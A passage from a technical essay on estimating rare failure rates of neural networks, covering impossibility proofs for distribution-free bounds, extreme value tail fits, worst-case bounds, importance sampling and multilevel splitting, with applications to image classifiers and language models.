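This example leads to a general proof. Suppose a method turns n independent trials into a 95% upper bound B on the failure rate, and is valid for every distribution. Let F be the distribution of trials for some classifier, possibly an excellent one. Let G be the distribution in which a trial comes from F with probability 1 − ε and is a certain failure with probability ε.

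1. The failure rate under G is at least ε. Since the method is valid for G, B falls below ε in at most 5% of samples from G.
2. With probability (1 − ε)^n, a sample from G contains none of the added failures. It is then an ordinary sample from F, and the method treats it as one.
3. The chance that B falls below ε on a sample from G is therefore at least (1 − ε)^n times the same chance for F.

Combining these gives

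P(B < ε under F) ≤ 0.05/(1 − ε)^n.

For a rate of one in a million and 10,000 trials, the right-hand side is 0.0505. So even if the classifier never fails, at most about 5% of samples can produce a bound below one in a million. A method could achieve 5% without using the data, by reporting a bound of 0 one time in twenty and a bound of 1 otherwise.

By the same formula, B can fall below 1/n in at most 14% of samples and below 2/n in at most 37%. The formula imposes no limit from about 3/n upwards, and 3/n is the bound the rule of three gives whenever a sample contains no failures. No method that is valid for every distribution can reliably improve on that bound.

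The proof holds whatever the tester records, whether margins, all the logits or every activation in the network, because a sample without the added failures looks the same under F and G. Margins can therefore tighten a valid bound only under an assumption that excludes distributions like G.

Point estimates face a similar limit. Suppose one classifier fails once in a billion trials, and another is identical except that an added one in a million trials is certain to fail. In 99% of cases, a sample of 10,000 trials from the second contains none of these added failures, so it looks just like a sample from the first. No estimate can be within a factor of ten of both true rates, so averaged over the two classifiers, any method achieves that accuracy at most about half the time.

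Gruffaz and colleagues describe the same obstacle for methods that set a classifier's cut-off without assumptions about the scores. If the cut-off lies just beyond the worst of N positives, the confidence that the miss rate is below a rate α much smaller than 1/N is only about αN. With 10,000 positives and a target miss rate of one in a million, that confidence is about 1%. They turn to extreme value theory because improving on this seems to require stronger assumptions.

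### Assumptions that avoid the limit

One way to exclude G is to assume that the scores belong to a known family, such as the normal or power-normal distributions, because adding a few guaranteed failures to a normal distribution gives one that isn't normal. This is why Günther and Liggesmeyer's bound can fall well below 3/n. Testing whether the same sample fits the family adds little protection, as we saw with RoMA. If a test wrongly rejects 5% of samples of 10,000 scores from F, it rejects at most about 6% of those from G when ε is one in a million.

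Zhou avoids a related mistake when comparing the average scores of two language models. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the averages are equal, so Zhou requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within a set tolerance. Ideally, a tester would have similar evidence that her fitted tail is accurate at the failure level, but she can't compute such an interval without data from that region or another assumption about it.

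POT relies on the regularity assumption that the tail above the threshold is already close to its limiting form. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem guarantees only that the tail approaches this form as the threshold rises. If a network treats stickered signs differently from clean ones, there is no reason to expect the tail to be close to that form at the top 1% or any other chosen threshold.

A limit on how fast the margin can change is easier to justify, because the tester can calculate it from the network's weights. Suppose that she adds normal noise with standard deviation s to each pixel, and that the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance. By a standard result called Gaussian concentration, the chance that the margin drops t or more below its mean is at most

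exp(−t²/(2L²s²)).

This holds for any network that respects the limit L, however irregular its tail.

If the mean margin is 1.5, s is 0.1 and L is 3, the failure rate is at most 3.7 in a million. If L is 6, the bound rises to 4.4%. The tester therefore needs a proven upper limit on L that isn't much too high. Multiplying the maximum stretch factors of all the layers gives a proven limit, but for a deep network this is usually far above the true maximum. An estimate from random samples, like the one in a CLEVER score, could be too low, which would make the bound invalid.

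This approach also depends on knowing the distribution of the inputs. The tester knows the noise distribution because she generates the noise herself, but she knows the distribution of photographs of real signs only through her sample. If the network misreads even one possible picture, we can build G by making that picture slightly more common, and the proof applies again, even if she knows every weight in the network.

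### Extrapolation in other kinds of engineering

Engineers routinely extrapolate beyond their data. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, give the example of an engineer who has 200 years of wind speeds for New York City and must design a skyscraper for a wind that comes about once in 1,000 years. Similarly, a reinsurer with a few decades of records needs enough capital to survive all but about one loss in 200 years. Blanchet and Murthy consider extreme value theory a reasonable tool for such problems, even though its assumptions are "rather difficult (or impossible) to verify".

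These extrapolations are much shorter than the ones classifiers require. The wind forecast has a depth of 1/5, and the reinsurer's is similar. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million from 10,000 trials has a depth of 1/100, and the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ would have a depth of 1/100,000.

Engineers can also draw on knowledge from outside the sample. Blanchet and Murthy mention physical principles for wind and economic ones for insurance losses, and treat purely statistical extrapolation as an option when such principles are missing. Wind records can also mix different populations, such as hurricanes and ordinary storms, but meteorologists know about hurricanes and can analyse them separately. There is no comparable theory of which rare inputs a network will treat differently.

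When a decision has to be made before more data can be collected, a fitted tail may still give the best available guess, but its stated uncertainty will usually be too small. Blanchet and Murthy quote a warning that the usual measures of uncertainty in extreme value forecasts are only lower bounds, because they leave out the possibility that the model is wrong.

### Worst-case bounds from the shape of the tail

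A middle way is to make a weaker assumption about the tail and calculate the highest failure rate consistent with it. *On Optimization over Tail Distributions* (2017) reviews several kinds of assumptions researchers have used for this, including limits on the distribution's shape and on its distance from a reference model.

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that the density is convex beyond a threshold, meaning that it falls less and less steeply. All the common distributions have this property far enough into the tail. The tester estimates three quantities at the threshold: the probability β of exceeding it, the density's height η, and the density's steepness ν. A computer then finds the convex tail that matches these estimates and makes the event of interest as likely as possible. This search is manageable because, as Lam and Mottet prove,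 the worst-case density has at most three straight segments, the last of which may stretch towards infinity.

The resulting bound is valid if the true tail is one of those allowed, because the worst allowed tail then can't have a lower failure rate than the true one. Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023) show in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* that if the assumptions and estimated limits all hold at once with 95% confidence, the bound does too.

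They also give a simple formula for the probability of exceeding a distant level. A straight line that starts at height η and falls with slope −ν reaches zero after a distance of η/ν, enclosing a triangle of area η²/(2ν). A convex density can't go below this line, so at least that much probability must stay near the threshold. The rest can be arbitrarily far out. For any failure level beyond the end of the triangle, the worst-case failure rate is therefore

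β − η²/(2ν).

For an exponential tail, the bound equals β/2. With the threshold at the top 1%, it is 0.5% at every distant failure level, which is 5,000 times too high when the true rate is one in a million. If the tester raises the threshold until only ten of 10,000 trials exceed it, the bound is 5 in 10,000. This is looser than the rule of three's 3 in 10,000, even if she knows η and ν exactly.

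Convexity doesn't help, for the reason given in the earlier proof. We can spread the added failures in a thin layer that declines over a very wide range, instead of adding them at one point. The density remains convex, and nearly all of the added probability still lies beyond the failure level. To do better, the tester has to assume a limit on how slowly the tail can fall.

The method is more useful for the probability that a score falls in a short interval, because a convex density can't concentrate much probability there. Lam and Mottet drew 200 lognormal observations, computed 95% limits for several intervals, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The table compares their upper limits, computed with a threshold of 3.1, to those from a GPD fitted to the observations above 1.8.

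| Interval | True probability | Mean worst-case bound | Bound above truth | Mean GPD upper limit | Limit above truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 94% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 62% |
| 6 to 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 100% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 37% |

For the farthest interval, a few very high values pulled the average GPD limit up to about 30 times the true probability, yet the limit fell below the truth in 63% of samples. This was probably partly because Lam and Mottet used symmetric confidence intervals, which suit such lopsided estimates badly, so a more suitable GPD interval might have done better. The worst-case bound was valid nearly every time but was more than 600 times too high for that interval. Lam and Mottet recommend the GPD to those who want the right order of magnitude and the worst-case bound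 to those who need a guarantee.

Bai, Lam and Zhang measured how much each shape assumption tightens the bounds. They used samples of 500 from three distributions and bounded the probability of an interval whose true probability was 0.5%. Without a shape assumption, the bounds averaged 14 to 21 times the true value. Assuming that the density only falls beyond the threshold reduced this to between 5 and 10 times, and assuming convexity reduced it to between 3 and 7. At least 99% of the bounds were valid in every setting, well above the intended 95%. But a sample of 500 contains on average two or three observations from that interval, so the experiment did not test extrapolation far beyond the data.

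### Worst-case bounds from a distance

Blanchet and Murthy instead start from a fitted extreme value model and consider every distribution within a chosen distance of it. The most common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability density under the alternative distribution to its density under the fitted one, averaged over outcomes drawn from the alternative.

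If the fitted failure rate is q, the highest rate p within a KL divergence of δ is the solution above q of

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = δ.

With δ = 0.1, a fitted rate of one in a million gives a bound of 1.2%, and one in a billion still gives 0.7%, so the bound hardly depends on the fit. Blanchet and Murthy prove that this problem is general, since however small δ is, the allowed distributions include some whose tail probability shrinks only as 1/(ln q)².

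They therefore also use a family of divergences with a parameter α, in which α = 1 is the KL divergence and larger values exclude the heaviest tails. For α = 2, the worst-case failure rate is roughly proportional to the square root of the fitted rate q, so a fitted rate of one in a million becomes some multiple of one in a thousand. A positive fitted ξ becomes αξ/(α − 1) in the worst-case tail, which is 2ξ for α = 2. In one of their examples, ordinary extreme value theory severely underestimated an extreme level, while the more cautious procedure covered it.

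The tester still has to choose δ, which is difficult. The stickered signs, for example, raise the failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, but if we record only whether each trial fails, the KL divergence between the two cases is 0.00015. The bound stays below two in a million only if δ is less than 4 × 10⁻⁷. Telling apart two distributions that close takes on the order of 1/δ trials, which here is more than two million, enough that the tester could count failures instead.

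### When the inputs change

Even a valid bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose that a share ε of the inputs in use are of a new kind, on which the classifier fails with probability r. If its failure rate on the old kind is p, the overall rate becomes

(1 − ε)p + εr.

When the failure rate p is one in a million, adding one new input per million that the classifier always fails on is enough to double it. A test meant to rule out rarer failures therefore needs inputs that match the real ones more closely.

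A change in how often familiar inputs appear can also have a large effect on the failure rate. Suppose snow covers one sign in 100,000 in the test data, and the network misreads half of the covered signs. If its failure rate on other signs is one in a million, the overall rate is about 6 in a million. In a snowy week, when one sign in ten is covered, the failure rate is about 5%, more than 8,000 times as high, even though the network and its margin on each picture haven't changed.

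A bound from the test can carry over to use if the tester knows that no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the test rate. In the snow example, c is 10,000, so a test rate of 6 in a million guarantees only that the rate in use is at most 6%. If the tester has labelled the snowy signs, she can do better by estimating their failure rate separately and weighting it by how common snow will be. If an input can occur in use but never could in the test, no such c exists.

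An attacker can change the input distribution most extremely by submitting the same misclassified input every time. If a classifier fails on one particular picture in a billion, its failure rate may be 10⁻⁹ under random sampling, but it is 1 when an attacker submits only that picture.

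## Reaching rare failures by directed sampling

A fitted tail extends a curve into a region where the tester has no data. If she can generate trials herself, she can collect data there instead by sampling small margins more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but she needs to know how likely each input is, or at least how much more likely one input is than another. She knows this for random noise, artificial prompts and a language model's choice of tokens. She usually doesn't know it for photographs of real signs, although she may know how common certain groups are, such as signs covered in snow.

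### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the classifier fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all inputs. Now choose another distribution, Q, that produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) gives

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The failure rate is the average of f(x) over inputs drawn from Q, with each input weighted by P(x)/Q(x). To estimate it, the tester draws from Q, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of draws. The identity holds as long as Q can produce every input on which the classifier fails.

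In the earlier snow example, snow covered one sign in 100,000 and the network misread half of the covered signs. If it makes no other errors, its failure rate is 5 in a million. The tester draws 1,000 signs from a collection in which half are snowy. Each snowy sign has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 1/50,000. About 250 of her signs fail, so her estimate is (250 × 1/50,000)/1,000, which is 5 in a million. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Naive sampling would need more than 60 million signs to be as precise.

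For random noise, the margin can be used to choose the direction in which to shift the sampling. If the margin is linear in the noise and the noise is normal, the margin depends only on the noise in one direction, measured by a standard normal variable x. Suppose the network fails when x exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million trials. If the tester instead draws x from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 with the same variance, about half the draws are failures, each weighted by e^(4.75²/2 − 4.75x). With 1,000 draws, the relative standard error is about 7%. Naive sampling would need nearly 190 million trials to be as precise.

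Importance sampling goes wrong when samples from Q rarely include some of the failures. Suppose that the network also misreads half of the stickered signs from the previous section, which make up one sign in 10,000, so that the true failure rate is 55 in a million. The tester doesn't know about the stickers and samples as before. Her 500 signs without snow have a 97.5% chance of containing no misread stickered sign, and her estimate is then still 5 in a million, which is 11 times too low. In the other 2.5% of runs, a misread stickered sign turns up with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2,000 in a million, which is 36 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is correct, but almost every run gives a figure that is far too low. She can't detect the problem from the standard error, which is still about 5% in a run without a misread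 stickered sign.

Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods often went wrong in the same way, by finding no failures at all.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, try to find the failure regions before sampling them. One of their test cases is a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous aircraft. They fit a statistical model that predicts how likely the system is to fail under any given conditions. They choose new tests to explore untried conditions, refine the boundary between success and failure, and sample the predicted failure regions. They then estimate the failure rate by importance sampling on the fitted model. This saves many runs of the real system, but instead of assuming a shape for the tail, it assumes that the failure probability varies smoothly with the conditions. The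 model interpolates between the conditions tested, so it will miss a narrow failure region if no test falls inside it.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches the failures in stages. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K for the shortfall S, with the last one at zero. An input can reach a level only if it has reached all the lower ones, so

P(S ≥ 0) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ 0 | S ≥ L_(K−1)).

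Each factor can be large enough to measure by counting, even if the product is tiny.

Suppose a picture's shortfalls under random noise are normally distributed, with a mean of −4.75 and a standard deviation of 1. The tester doesn't know this and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies and set the first level at the 100th highest shortfall.
2. Keep those 100 copies and duplicate them at random until there are 1,000 again.
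3. Change the noise in each copy by a series of small random steps. Reject any step that takes the shortfall below the current level, and reject others just often enough to preserve the original noise distribution.
4. Set the next level at the 100th highest shortfall of the new set, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

Step 3 is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples a distribution by taking random steps through it. After enough steps, the copies are close to a fresh random sample of all the noise that reaches the current level. The levels would typically look like this.

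| Level | Share reaching it from the level before | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| −3.47 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| −2.42 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| −1.66 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −1.03 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| −0.49 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 in a million |

If the copies at each level were independent, the relative error would be about √(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 23%. Naive sampling would need about 18 million trials to reach the same error. With 100 steps per copy at each of the five intermediate levels, splitting takes about half a million runs of the network.

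The calculation does not use the normal distribution. If the score had bent sharply at −1, the spacing of the last two levels would have changed, but the product would still have been right. Splitting relies on the random steps reaching every part of the region above each level. Like RoMA's normality test, it can therefore miss an isolated region where the network fails with no near misses around it. If none of the first 1,000 copies falls in that region, the later copies descend from ordinary near misses, and the estimate omits the region unless one of them happens to step into it.

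### Tests on image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, brought splitting to neural networks. Their score for image classifiers is the shortfall computed from logits, with the class the network gives the clean image in place of the correct class. The algorithm would run forever on a network that never fails, so they make it stop and return zero once the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum.

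The best check of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for it, and formal verification had established that the network could violate 172 of them but not the other 328. Splitting, with 10,000 inputs per level and 1,000 steps per input, found violations of all 172 and estimated a rate of zero for the rest. Naive sampling with ten billion trials missed eight of the 172, so the violation rates for those eight are probably below about 3 in ten billion. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, and a naive one took 3 minutes.

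For properties the network violated more often, splitting and naive sampling gave matching rates. Webb and colleagues examined the bias of splitting only where the rate was above about 3 in ten million, because naive sampling was too imprecise below that. Keeping the top tenth at each level worked well, but keeping a quarter or a half introduced some bias for the rarer violations.

With these settings, each level takes ten million runs of the network. By the formula above, naive sampling would need less than four times as many runs as splitting to measure a rate of one in a million equally well. At one in a billion it would need about 1,500 times as many, because the number of runs grows with the number of levels for splitting and with 1/p for naive sampling.

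Webb and colleagues also tested networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, the largest of which was a DenseNet with about two million parameters. Splitting agreed with naive sampling wherever naive sampling was feasible, and the comparison for DenseNet used five million naive trials. The photographs needed more steps per copy than the digits, probably because they have about four times as many pixel values. In another experiment the minimum rate was e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and rates near that are too small to check by counting failures.

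### A test with a stated confidence

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*. They ran it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. They keep N noisy copies and at each step replace only the one with the lowest shortfall, drawing the new copy from those above that level. If the replacements are independent draws, the negative logarithm of the tail probability at the current level rises at each step by a random amount that averages 1/N. Its distribution after m steps is known exactly, whatever the shape of the tail.

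The tester picks a critical failure rate and a confidence level, then calculates how many steps she must take without a failure for the network to pass. A network that never fails therefore always passes. For a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ at 99% confidence with N = 2, she needs 64 steps. Each step takes about 50 runs of the network, so the whole test takes about 3,200 runs. Establishing the same bound by counting failures would take 46 billion trials without a failure.

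The method can also estimate the failure rate. If it reaches a failure after k replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^k, but this is inaccurate with N = 2. At a true rate of 10⁻¹⁰, k is about 46 on average, and 2⁻⁴⁶ is about 7,000 times too low. The estimate is unbiased only because a few runs end early and give very high estimates. A larger N reduces this error but takes more steps.

The 99% confidence depends on the replacements being independent. Tit and colleagues prove that their procedure approaches independence as the number of random moves per replacement grows, but 50 moves may be far too few if the dangerous region is in several pieces. The impossibility argument of the previous section also applies to testers who choose their inputs. The possible inputs of a network that never fails can be divided into a million regions of equal probability. A test with 3,200 runs can sample at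 most 3,200 of these regions, so at least one region has no more than a 0.32% chance of being sampled. If the network is altered to fail everywhere in that region, its failure rate becomes one in a million, but it still passes the test for a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ at least 99.7% of the time.

Trained networks may rarely contain such well-hidden regions. That is an empirical claim about networks, however, and the confidence level takes it for granted.

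*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses gradients, which the earlier methods ignore even though neural network software computes them easily. The gradient of the margin shows how to change each pixel to move closer to a failure, so using it should make the search faster. But the gradient can be misleading where the network's gradients are hidden, as in Goodfellow's staircase.

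### Rare completions of a small language model

The 2026 studies apply these ideas to whole responses from language models. Whereas Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered model, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, leave the model as it is and alter its finished text. They studied TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Their score is the automated readability index,

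4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43,

which roughly tracks the school year a reader needs. They capped it at 15. The prompt was always the same opening about a rhinoceros, and each completion had 100 tokens.

To reach high scores, the method samples from a tilted distribution, in which each completion's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(βφ), where φ is its score and β sets the tilt's strength. At each step, the method cuts the current completion at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It keeps the new version if the score rises, and keeps it with probability e^(−βd) if the score falls by d. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the method needs only the text and works through an ordinary interface.

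The samples came from ten strengths of tilt in each direction and were combined by importance sampling. The weights depend on a normalising constant for each tilt. These constants are unknown in advance, so they are estimated together, which works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping ranges of scores.

Naive and tilted sampling each generated about 400 million tokens, so the comparison was fair. Naive sampling produced 4.2 million stories, with few or none of them in the tails. The tilted samples covered the whole range and gave estimates for scores orders of magnitude rarer. Dorman and colleagues found similar gains for four other prompts, except in one tail for one prompt.

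The rarest scores have no direct count to compare against, so they estimated the error there from the sampled chains themselves. They computed 96% intervals by resampling whole chains of stories 100 times, and these were much narrower in the tails than the intervals from naive sampling. They also repeated the analysis with only the first half of each chain. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly as much as their own value. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. They discarded the tilts whose chains disagreed too much. Some strongly tilted chains had become stuck on a single extreme story.

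Many of the stories that were hardest to read had collapsed into repetition, such as a character called "Trurururu" followed by a word that repeated "ru" dozens of times. Among ordinary stories, those with higher scores were slightly less probable under the model, but the repetitive stories had both high scores and high probabilities. A curve fitted to ordinary stories would extrapolate from long words and long sentences, whereas the far tail came from repetition.

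### Runaway responses from larger models

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt instead. They draw 200 random normal numbers and convert them into 40 tokens using the internal word representations of a second model, the surrogate. The prompts are gibberish in mixed scripts, but their distribution is known exactly, so splitting can move through it in small steps. The method needs only the target model's responses. Most of the target models were set to always choose the most likely next token, so each prompt had only one possible response.

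The two target failures were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition, measured by the share of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences. The search kept the top 100 of 1,000 prompts at each level. For repetition in Qwen3-14B, with the model as its own surrogate, 10% of prompts passed each of three intermediate levels, and 41% of the last set reached the target. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.41, or 4.1 in 10,000, from 3,700 responses. At that rate, the same number of random prompts would have produced one or two such responses.

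Estimates for ten open-weight models ranged from that figure to 1, the rate for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past 20,000 tokens on every prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort did so on about 3 prompts in 10,000, and GPT-5.4 on about 1 in 76. These rates are for gibberish prompts and, according to Eshra and colleagues, do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. They also depend heavily on which gibberish is used. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the rate of very long responses was 55% with one surrogate and 0.9% with another.

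In four settings, they compared five splitting runs with naive sampling, and the average of the runs was inside the naive 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only within the range these comparisons cover. They also note that tied scores can bias the estimates. In one run with Qwen3-14B, two successive levels both came out at 275 tokens, so the second level made no progress, although the calculation assumes that each level is ten times rarer than the one before. They reported no estimate for that run.

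### Testing a fitted tail at greater depth

Directed sampling can also show whether a fitted tail is right. A tester with one picture no longer needs the fit if splitting reaches the failure level. But a tester with 10,000 pictures may have too little compute to run splitting on most of them, and so must rely on fits. She could pick 60 pictures at random, run splitting on those, and compare the results with the fits. If all 60 fits are within a factor of ten of the splitting results, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of all the fits are off by more than that.

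For each picture in the test, she could proceed as follows.

1. Fit the tail to 10,000 random trials, and write down the probabilities it predicts at several levels before looking at any more data.
2. Run ten million new random trials. At a level that one trial in 100,000 reaches, this gives about 100 exceedances and a relative error of 10%.
3. Check that splitting agrees with these trials at the levels where both are precise.
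4. Continue splitting to the deepest level she can afford, from several independent starts, and compare the results with the fit at every level on the way.

Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁸ by directed sampling tests the fit at a depth of 1/10,000, in the terms used earlier for forecasts, compared with at most 1/900 for the line through the ten worst queries. The intermediate levels also show where the fit starts to go wrong.

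The results for Qwen3-14B show that a fit can greatly underestimate a failure rate. When the model served as its own surrogate, 10% of its responses exceeded about 440 tokens and 1% exceeded about 645. An exponential tail through those two points puts the probability of a response reaching 20,000 tokens at around 10⁻⁹⁶, and even a power law gives only 10⁻¹¹. The estimate from splitting was 3.3 in 1,000. Once a response failed to stop, it usually ran to the limit, so about a third of the longest 1% were at least 20,000 tokens long. A sample of 100 prompts would have a 72% chance of producing no response that long.

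A single failing input found by directed search refutes any POT fit whose endpoint lies short of failure. Agreement between a fit and the splitting runs is weaker evidence, because both may have missed the same region. The ten million random trials help because they sample every kind of input in its true proportion. If they contain no isolated failures, the rate of such failures is at most about 3 in ten million, with 95% confidence.

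A fit that passes is accurate for that network and noise distribution, down to the failure rate tested, provided the sampling missed nothing important. It may still be wrong at lower rates. With normal shortfalls, for example, a typical POT fit was nearly right at one in a million but 20 times too low at one in ten billion.

Causes of failure that are too rare to affect the test are harder to allow for. Suppose the deepest level tested has a probability of one in a million, measured with a standard error of 20%. An unrelated fault that makes the network fail once in ten million trials would raise the measured probability by only 10%, too little to distinguish from chance. If the fit then gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the true rate is about 100 times higher.
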